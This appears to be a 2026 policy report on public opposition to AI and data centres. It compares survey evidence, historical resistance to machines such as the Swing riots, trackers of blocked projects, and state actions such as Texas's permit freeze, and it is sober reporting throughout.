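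The figure therefore measures awareness, not distance, but it still means that most opponents aren't complaining about a particular building they can see or hear. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026), Milltown found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did. Milltown sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in concluding that attitudes are the problem. But Pew also found that distance made little difference to people's views.

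An experiment gives better evidence than a correlation. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised survey experiment that compared a data centre with a warehouse, a nuclear plant and a landfill. The institute concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated the data centre as a question about the whole AI industry. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) likewise found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than other people are. They are also more negative about other developments, but the gap is smaller.

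The Annenberg results don't fit this explanation well. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months while opinion of AI stayed the same, which would not be expected if people were simply judging AI when they judged a data centre. Heavy users of AI were also much less likely than people who never use it to expect it to harm the country (29% compared with 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

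Attitudes to AI may help determine who opposes data centres but not explain why opposition grew in 2026. It more likely grew because more people heard about the build-out. The Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) reports that in January, 67% of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, against 42% of those who had heard a little. Causation could run either way, since people who dislike data centres may read more about them. The growth also fits the thermostatic model, in which people want less of something as they get more of it.

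### Britain, China and India

British opinion is also wary, and has moved towards regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025) notes that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the 2022 survey. TechRound's *Public Don’t Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* reports that in later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

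The share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Only 29% said such products excited them, compared with an average of 51% across 32 countries.

Much of that gap comes from Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of those in emerging economies, including China and India, were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The true gap could be smaller, because online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated people in cities, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

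Public First says opposition to data centres is, for now, uniquely American. If it stays that way, companies could build more of their capacity abroad, much as GM farming grew in the Americas when Europe refused it.

### Why people use what they would vote against

More than a billion people use AI worldwide. In the United States, 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. About a quarter used them every day. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of people with jobs used chatbots for work. Pew's earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT, which 8% of workers had used for their job in 2023 and 28% in 2025. Those figures aren't strictly comparable with the new one, but chatbot use at work has clearly risen.

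These users may be acting consistently with their views. In the October poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, although most thought it was bad for society. Someone who believes both has good reason both to use AI and to vote for limits on it.

Suppose a worker gets $30 a month of value from a chatbot, but thinks AI as a whole costs her household $50 a month in higher bills and lower pay. A hundred million other people are in the same position. If she stops using it, she loses the $30, and her household still loses almost the full $50 because everyone else keeps using it. If a law stopped everyone from using AI, she would lose $30 and save $50. So it makes sense for her to keep using AI and support the law.

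She gives up even less by opposing a local data centre. The company can run her chatbot from another state, so she keeps the $30 and avoids the noise, the construction traffic and perhaps a higher bill. This would explain why heavy users of AI oppose local data centres about as often as people who never use it.

Some people also use AI without much choice. Employers adopt it for their whole staff, and search engines put AI summaries above their results, which 60% of Americans read. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) found that 70% of British adults think avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. Counting every user as a supporter would therefore overstate how much consent the industry has.

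When people use AI, they bring in revenue that pays for further building. While companies are short of compute, a customer who leaves frees capacity for another, so a boycott would slow the build-out only if it cut total demand enough to change what investors expect. A vote against a data centre needs far fewer people, since a handful of council members can refuse a site. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* points out that technology firms largely control when they release AI products, but need local permits to build data centres. People who object to the products may therefore fight data centres because they are the only part of the industry that needs their permission.

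Of the two acts, the vote therefore had more power to limit the pace in 2026. Whether it did so depends on the other inputs. Clark and Halsey argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (February 2026) that ageing grids and slow connections were a far greater risk to the build-out than community opposition, even though residents were already halting projects.

### People who limit their own use

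In the King's College survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security. Gen Z, the youngest adults, are more likely than others both to use AI regularly and to limit their use (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, survey report *AI*, 2026). They are also very confident in their ability to use it, so lack of skill doesn't explain why they limit their use.

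QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, became much more popular after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War in February 2026 (Euronews, 2026). But someone who switches from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot still uses about as much AI.

Doubts about quality may limit AI use more than protest does. In a British survey of 3,727 adults, 38% named lack of trust in AI's output as the main barrier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*. Making AI more reliable can overcome that barrier, but it can't overcome an objection to what the company developing it stands for.

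### Unions and licensed professions

Workers have more power when they refuse together. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and its new contract barred film and television studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed, so the contract protected their pay and credit more than it restricted AI.

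American dockworkers won a stricter rule. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and its six-year contract, ratified in 2025, bans fully automated terminals. The ban affects cranes and vehicles more than chatbots, but it does limit a labour-saving technology. The union could win it because importers on the Atlantic coast have few other ways to land a container. Most office workers don't have that advantage, and only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union.

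Licensed professions can ask the state to protect them. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for administrative work. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support and 20% for medical advice. A state can much more easily stop a clinic from selling AI therapy than stop someone from describing their troubles to a general chatbot at home.

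Licensing has more effect when a task legally needs a professional's signature, as with a prescription. AI can draft the document, but a person must check it. If checking takes a quarter as long as the whole job used to, each professional can do at most four times as much, however fast the AI becomes. Signature requirements may prove the most durable limit on AI at work. But the rules mostly predate AI, and many patients and clients want them for reasons unrelated to protecting jobs.

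### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are easier to resist than software because people can see and block them. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid robotaxis in San Francisco around the clock. City officials had objected, and the fire department complained that the cars got in its crews' way. Protesters found that they could immobilise a car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet, but neither the protests nor the city's objections stopped the service.

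An accident that October did more. A Cruise car struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. But Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate in San Francisco, and its total paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025.

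Opponents of robotaxis had an easier task in New York than in California because, as with other policies, preventing a new permission was easier than taking one back. In New York, the companies needed a change in the law. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. In California, the state already had the power to approve robotaxis over a city's objections.

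### A grading formula that lasted four days

England's 2020 exam grading is the best-known case of protest forcing a government to withdraw an automated system. The system was a statistical formula, much simpler than modern AI, but people's objections to it would apply equally to AI.

The government had cancelled exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils in order. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the predictions to be too generous, so it relied mainly on each school's results in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted those results for the ability of the current class and assigned grades in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school that had not recently produced a top grade was unlikely to get one. For classes of five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions instead. Private schools had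 more classes that small, so their pupils benefited more often.

On 13 August, pupils taking A-levels, the exams that decide university places, learned that the formula had put 39% of grades below their teachers' predictions. Pupils, many of whom had just lost a university place, protested outside the education ministry, and MPs from the governing party complained. On 17 August the government gave way and let each pupil have the higher of the two grades, which raised the share of top grades (A or A*) from about 28% to 38%.

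The protest worked unusually fast because hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. They knew which minister to blame, and an alternative was ready. Few uses of AI expose a government or company in this way. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software was involved, and won't meet the other rejected applicants at a protest.

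### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The strongest historical evidence that labour-saving machines can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm labourers had long spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from the stalks by hand. Threshing machines took that work away in the season when labourers had little else to do. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers burned barns, smashed machines and sent threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

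In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They identified where farmers had adopted the machines, partly from old newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment for sale, and compared those locations with records of almost 3,000 incidents. Unrest was about twice as common in parishes with threshing machines as in those without.

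That alone does not prove the machines caused the riots, since poor or badly run parishes might have had more of both. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, but should not have caused riots by itself. Parishes with heavier soil had more machines and more riots, which supports a causal link. The method fails if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to unrest for some other reason, such as a greater shortage of winter work.

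They found that machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work, and to more where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private farms, had already made them poorer. The same number of jobs lost to AI might therefore provoke much more resistance in a weak economy than in a booming one. Similarly, Axios quotes Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, as expecting a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI.

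The riots also seem to have slowed the spread of threshing machines. The government hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was cheap, so many farmers gained little from a machine and had good reason to give it up once owning one put their barns at risk.

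### Has resistance slowed adoption?

The figures for AI show nothing comparable. Chatbot use in America rose by about half in less than two years, when dislike of AI was already widespread. Resistance has kept robotaxis out of most of New York State, automated terminals out of East Coast ports and AI therapists out of business in Illinois. These limits matter to the people affected, but they cover a small part of what AI does, and other people's use has grown so fast that the limits don't show up in the national totals.

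Adoption has grown steadily, but it might have grown faster without any resistance. If 42% of people in Britain deliberately limit their use, many of them will still count as users in a survey that only measures whether people ever open a chatbot. Their resistance would instead reduce how much work they hand over to AI and how much their employers will pay for it. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar firms or occupations with and without a rule against AI, as Caprettini and Voth did with parishes.

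## How much data-centre capacity has local opposition stopped?

Two groups that track American data centres give very different answers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. That autumn, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows construction site by site, concluded that more than 300 local bans would probably delay only three projects.

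Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis could both be roughly right, because they count different things. Data Center Watch counts proposals, most of which are years from opening, if they ever open. SemiAnalysis counts delays to data centres it already expected to be finished. Their figures suggest that opponents have stopped many proposals, but very little of the capacity that companies would otherwise have had by the end of 2027.

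### What Data Center Watch counts

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, has the count that is easiest to check because it names every project. Researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states. They classed a project as blocked if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it because of local opposition, and as delayed if opponents had disrupted its timetable but the developer was still seeking approval. On those definitions, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion over about two years.

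The list has only 16 projects. One in Arizona makes up almost four-fifths of the blocked value, and two in Virginia make up almost four-fifths of the delayed value. A project counts at its full value however short the delay. In Santa Clara, California, planners refused a permit in March 2024, and the city council granted it five months later. The $79 million listed for that project is only what the developer paid for the property. Three other projects, two of them Amazon's, add nothing to the total because nobody disclosed their cost.

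It is also hard to say why a project failed. Data Center Watch warns that grid capacity, regulation and the market usually play a part alongside local opposition. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew a 250-megawatt project and blamed changes to the zoning rules (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). Residents had been protesting and petitioning against the project, and may have contributed to those changes.

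The totals have since grown, but unevenly. Data Center Watch put the total for the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, while Fortune (2026) gives $156 billion for the whole year. After reaching $130 billion in early 2026, the total fell the next quarter to $68 billion across 45 projects, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A few huge projects can change the total this much, so the fall is poor evidence that opposition weakened.

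TechSpot reports that those 45 projects were more than half of the large ones the group began tracking that quarter. But the group looks for disputes, so that share overstates the risk to an ordinary data centre, as with the study of troubled renewable projects. Industrial Info Resources lists 2,441 American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion in total. Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 come to about 8% of that.

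Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro, counts only cancellations. It found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, and the cancelled projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Cancellations were far higher in 2026, passing $260 billion by early October, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in the third quarter alone at $64 billion, a figure separate from the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first report.

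The groups behind these trackers sell their research. 10a Labs, which does research for AI and technology companies, funds Data Center Watch, and Exponent (2025) reports that Data Center Watch used both language models and human analysts to compile its first report. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for one quarterly report and sells project-level data separately, and Heatmap Pro is also a paid service. More companies will buy such research if they think opposition is a serious danger, but developers that use it to choose sites also have good reason to want it accurate.

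### Why 300 bans delayed three projects

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published its first estimate, that about 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity planned in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) restate it in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that 2.3 of 21 gigawatts were delayed, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027.

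The October figures also come from SemiAnalysis and the same analyst, Maya Barkin, so they are best read as an update rather than independent confirmation. In the update, the delayed share rose from about 7% to 11% within weeks. The October figures also leave out a pause on state permits in Texas.

Most bans have little effect because they don't cover the project's site, the permit it needs or the time when it needs it. If a county stops rezoning land for data centres for a year, developers can still build on land it rezoned last year, and a project that needs rezoning in 18 months loses no time. The ban delays only developers who need a rezoning decision during that year. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in restricted areas already had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the pause.

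Many bans cover places where nobody was about to build. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found no data centres in four Indiana counties with moratoriums, and no proposals beyond an early stage. Some local governments mainly want time to write rules. In Merrillville, Indiana, for example, the council president wanted to learn from a project under construction next door (Mural, 2026, *Harvard scholar*). Others are trying to stop specific projects. Near Detroit, the Ypsilanti utilities authority refused for a year to supply water or sewer services to data centres, including one that the University of Michigan was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

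The number of bans has grown quickly. The newsletter Interconnected, written by an investor, counted 55 active local moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by August. These counts don't measure lost construction, though writers sometimes treat them as if they did. The $64 billion of blocked and delayed projects in Data Center Watch's first report came mainly from withdrawn applications, postponed votes and lawsuits, but Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* attributes it to 54 local moratoriums.

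SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to large technology companies, equipment makers and investors, many of whom have money in the build-out and may like to hear that it is on schedule. It also wins customers by showing that rival forecasts are wrong. Its analysts check permits and utility filings against satellite images, which is a better way to follow construction than reading press releases. But only subscribers can see the full data, so outsiders cannot easily check which three projects it thinks are late.

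The 38 gigawatts is an ambitious forecast. SemiAnalysis expects companies worldwide to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. When its forecast was 43 gigawatts, the investor Brad Gerstner guessed that the real figure would be about 25, which *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports with some scorn. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, is also more cautious. It projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. If 50 gigawatts of new data centres ran at 60% of their capacity, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, half of the increase the agency projects over those five years. But even if only half of the 38 gigawatts opened on time, the 2.3 gigawatts held up by local bans would equal just 12% of what opened.

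### Why the totals are so far apart

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| **What it looks for** | Large projects that have met opposition | Delays to capacity in its own forecast |
| **Unit** | Announced dollars | Gigawatts |
| **Speculative proposals** | Counts them | Leaves most out, or dates them to 2028 or later |
| **A project that moves nearby** | One blocked project and one new one | No loss if the capacity still opens on time |
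| **Who pays** | 10a Labs and buyers of the reports | Technology companies, equipment makers and investors |

Speculative proposals account for much of the gap. Anyone with an option on some land can announce a data centre, and developers often apply in more places than they intend to build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, mostly from data centres, although the state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of the requested demand as "phantom". They think a project is likely to go ahead only once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits.

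A company that needs a single one-gigawatt campus might apply in three counties, where two refuse and the third agrees. A count of blocked projects would show two gigawatts lost, although the company got all the capacity it wanted. It may have ended up with a worse site or paid more for it, but that loss is much smaller.

Totals in dollars are even harder to interpret, because only some announcements include the cost of AI chips. Data Center Watch's first list includes a 300-megawatt campus for $3 billion and a 50-megawatt one for $500 million, both of which work out to $10 billion per gigawatt. Filling a gigawatt of buildings with AI chips can raise the cost to around $50 billion. Projects worth $130 billion would total 13 gigawatts at the lower price and 2.6 at the higher one.

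SemiAnalysis's method has the opposite weakness, because it can miss projects that opponents stop before they enter its forecast. A data centre can take more than four years to open after the land is bought. Most sites due to open in 2026 and 2027 therefore got their land and permits before opposition became widespread, and a rezoning that a council refused in 2026 may not reduce capacity until 2028 or later. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that there are far more early-stage proposals than anyone could build. If so, opponents can block many of them before construction slows.

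Neither group can count proposals that nobody makes. Opponents in some places organised on the rumour of a data centre, before any developer had filed plans. Developers also withdraw applications before a vote so that other counties cannot cite the refusal, and technology companies drop many sites without naming them. If opposition were reducing the overall number of proposals, counts of new ones should show a drop. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) found 84 new proposals above 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described the numbers as still at historic levels. This is only weak evidence that opposition isn't deterring proposals, since developers who expect refusals may apply in more places to be safe.

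### The $14 billion project that moved down the road

The largest blocked project on Data Center Watch's first list was a campus that the developer Tract planned for Goodyear and Buckeye, on the western edge of Phoenix, Arizona. Tract needed the local authorities to rezone the land. Residents urged officials to refuse because of the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources. Tract withdrew its application in May 2024.

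Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, near the airport. This time it had talked to the authorities first and had the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so it still counted the original as $14 billion blocked. Without the original project, the blocked total would have been about $4 billion.

Residents stopped the campus they objected to, and Tract lost some months and whatever it had spent on the application. Buckeye still stands to get a large data-centre campus. It is harder to say whether the computing capacity will arrive later as a result, because Tract prepares land for other companies to build on and neither site had a finished data centre.

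The largest project listed as delayed was a $24.7 billion complex that QTS and Compass planned beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. Residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued. In March 2026 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that the county's rezoning was invalid, and both companies gave up, according to the Warrington College of Business. By then the county had spent over $1.7 million defending the project. Opponents therefore achieved more than the label "delayed" suggested, although Knuhtsen and colleagues group Compass's withdrawal with proposals that mostly had no equipment on order and no grid connection.

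Opponents do more damage to a project that already has customers and funding. Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle and STACK Infrastructure are developing in southern New Mexico, was meant to run on its own two gas-fired power plants. The developers designed each plant to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter permit rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the gas turbines in favour of cleaner fuel cells.

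The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let it cross state land, other objectors had joined the federal case, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, though in June Oracle was still telling investors to expect it in the first half of 2027. A survey of the causes of delay could fairly attribute this one to a lack of power, but residents and state officials helped cause the shortage.

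Data centres are sometimes built even after residents vote against them. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. The developer had sued the township to overturn its zoning decision.

### Grid connections, chips, workers and money

Most late projects are delayed for more than one reason. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated in February 2026 that between 30% and 50% of the 140 projects due that year would be delayed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline attributed the delays to power shortages, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025, a record, but as much as 11 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

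Knuhtsen and colleagues think these estimates are badly wrong. They say two technology companies alone had more than the five gigawatts Sightline found under construction, and that the "late" projects were mostly announcements that nobody should have expected in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for buildings that the large technology companies own in North America, and by less than 5% for those they rent. Even if Sightline's larger estimate is right, it would not show that opposition caused most of the delay. In *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, Denning (2026) cites a different firm's estimate that half of the year's projects would be late, and blames access to electricity as well as residents.

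Some of the proposals that residents defeated would have failed anyway, because electricity is difficult to get quickly. In several cities, a new data centre may wait seven to ten years for a grid connection. Gas turbines take years to arrive, and the makers of one small part for large transformers quote three to five years. Companies pay 10–15% of the price in advance to keep their place in the queue. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) lists grid connections and power equipment among the main limits on growth, along with memory and chip packaging. The agency warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

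Companies can partly overcome a power shortage by spending more. The research institute Epoch AI pointed out in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so its owner can afford to pay far more than the usual price to get power sooner. This is why so many developers now install their own gas plants, and why a power shortage will slow construction less than the length of the grid queue suggests.

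Labour is scarce too. Introl, which sells data-centre services, estimates that the construction industry as a whole is short of 439,000 workers. The property firm CBRE, which earns fees from leasing data centres, found about six gigawatts under construction in the largest American markets at the end of 2025, slightly less than at the end of 2024. This is compatible with a record year for openings, because CBRE counts space for rent in established markets, while technology companies were building much of the new capacity for themselves, often in places with few data centres.

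The biggest companies were not short of money. Four of them planned to spend about $710 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, according to Industrial Info Resources. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that customers signed just under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases between January and mid-October 2026, although some developers had trouble raising funds. Investors have begun to factor in opposition. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "capital alone no longer clears a site", in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), and advised investors to assess political risk in the same way as land, power and labour.

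Power, including the equipment needed to deliver it, was most likely the binding constraint in 2025 and probably still was for most projects in 2026, but chip supply was becoming more of a constraint. In May the rating agency Moody's saw chip shortages as a more acute limit than local opposition, and SemiAnalysis thinks memory and processors may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If chips run short, blocked sites may matter even less.

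Local opposition was the limiting factor for some projects, such as the one in New Mexico. It also had some effect on the national total through power plants and pipelines, but nobody has measured how much. Only about 2.3 gigawatts of delay can be traced to local bans, too little to have set the national pace in either year.

### Dublin's four-year restriction

Dublin restricted data centres earlier than most American counties, and for longer. It was one of Europe's largest data-centre hubs, and by 2021 data centres used 14% of Ireland's electricity. That November the country's energy regulator rejected a formal moratorium, but told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether an applicant was in a congested part of the grid and could generate its own power. EirGrid then indicated it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

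The main reason for the grid restriction was a fear of blackouts. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin went further and voted to stop new data centres through the county's development plan, but the national government overruled them. The grid restriction stayed and had more effect than the vote, because a data centre with planning permission still cannot run without electricity.

Data centres' electricity use still rose by about three-quarters between 2021 and 2024, to 22% of the national total, because companies went on filling sites that already had connection agreements. This made the policy's effect hard to see in its first three years. The policy affected companies that wanted to start a new campus, and some of them looked to other European cities or tried to get power from the gas network.

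In December 2025 the regulator relaxed the policy, so developers can build in Dublin again. To connect, new data centres must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. They must also eventually meet 80% of their yearly use from new renewable sources in Ireland.

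## What happened when the opposition reached state governments?

Developers could not escape Dublin's restriction by moving to the next town, because it came from the bodies that control the electricity grid. American states hold similar powers, and in 2026 some began using them against data centres. New York and Oregon stopped issuing certain approvals. Texas stopped issuing environmental permits six weeks before an election and resumed less than two weeks afterwards. Voters in Texas and Georgia elected new governors who want longer pauses. The new governors can do little about most of the data centres due in 2027, which are already under construction, but much of the capacity planned for 2028 is now in doubt.

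### Why a state can stop more than a town can

If a county refuses to rezone land, the developer can try the county next door, as Tract did near Phoenix. This is one reason hundreds of local bans had delayed only three projects by October. A developer can't avoid a state's refusal this way, because it applies in every county.

States also have powers over data centres that towns usually lack. A data centre can take electricity from the grid or generate its own. State commissions regulate electricity companies, and state environmental agencies issue the air permits that gas turbines need. A state that withholds both grid connections and air permits therefore blocks both sources of power. Large building sites also need a permit for rainwater runoff, so the environmental agency can hold up construction before anyone installs a turbine.

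Ending a tax break is a weaker measure, because it raises the cost of a data centre but doesn't block it. Texas has exempted large data centres from its 6.25% sales tax since 2015. A fully equipped gigawatt of data centre capacity costs roughly $50 billion. If $40 billion of that were taxable, losing the exemption would add $2.5 billion, or 5%. A developer in a hurry would probably pay that, unless another state still offered an exemption and could supply power just as soon.

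### Maine, New York, Oregon and Congress

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres, covering those larger than 20 megawatts. The governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The veto may not settle the matter, because Hannah Pingree, who won the election to succeed Mills, has called for a pause (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

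In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the country's first statewide data-centre moratorium, which covers new "hyperscale" centres, the largest kind. Lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered similar limits, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Oregon at first froze only data centres on state land. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, until 1 July 2027.

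A national pause is much less likely. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without similar rules, making it harder for companies to build abroad instead. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). But the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. If its sponsors reintroduce it and it passes, President Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

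### Texas reverses itself twice

Texas matters most because it has a quarter of America's planned AI infrastructure, according to a CNN estimate cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Barkin and colleagues expect the state to supply close to 30% of the national capacity added in 2028.

Governor Greg Abbott had encouraged this growth. He signed the 2015 tax exemption, and in November 2025, at an event where Google announced a $40 billion investment, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer, rural communities, many of them Republican, were fighting projects over water, pollution and grid reliability. Abbott was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called in July for a moratorium until the legislature could pass new laws.

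Abbott moved towards that position in steps. In June he told the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and its regulator to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. At the end of the month he called for an end to the tax break he had signed. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused new connections during the audit. It covered electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbours.

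A developer could still try to avoid the August pause by building its own gas plant. On 21 September Abbott closed that route too by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and stormwater permits, to stop granting them to data centres. In his letter, quoted in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026), Abbott wrote that the freeze would last until ERCOT and the state's water planning board had finished their audits.

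The freeze was not complete. The advocacy groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen searched the agency's records and found 35 permitting actions for data-centre projects in the following weeks. As Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, the agency had

- fast-tracked 14 applications or assigned engineers to them
- approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects
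- certified emissions estimates for seven
- issued public notices for three.

Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that the agency had approved none. That reasonably defends most of the list, but not the 11 stormwater approvals. Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and required developers to apply on paper.

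Abbott lost to Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect nearby communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. ERCOT had received answers from 433 of 465 projects but had not published any findings. Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, notes that community impact was only one of several subjects Abbott had asked about. The permits resumed earlier than the terms of his September letter allowed.

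One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant with 35 turbines and about 750 megawatts of capacity. The plant will power a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX has proposed at its Starbase site near the Mexican border.

The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues had described a restart around 10 December as a fairly short interruption that some projects could absorb. The agency resumed permitting more than three weeks before that date, so the freeze by itself probably slowed the build-out very little. It was also too short to test whether permits had been what limited construction in Texas, since any rise in construction afterwards could just be projects catching up.

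Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause straight after the election, arguing that he had imposed it only to win. The timing is consistent with that, but Abbott favours data centres and, having lost, also had good reason to issue permits before his successor could stop them. Either way, electoral pressure produced a pause that ended soon after the vote. Ontario froze wind projects after its government had lost seats, while Texas's pause came before the election, when a promise to wait could still help the governor win votes.

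### The calendar for 2027

By early December nobody outside ERCOT had seen the audit's results, and what happens next depends mostly on a series of fixed dates.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT's full report on the audit |
| 17 December 2026 | Discussion by the Public Utility Commission |
| 12 January 2027 | The legislature meets |
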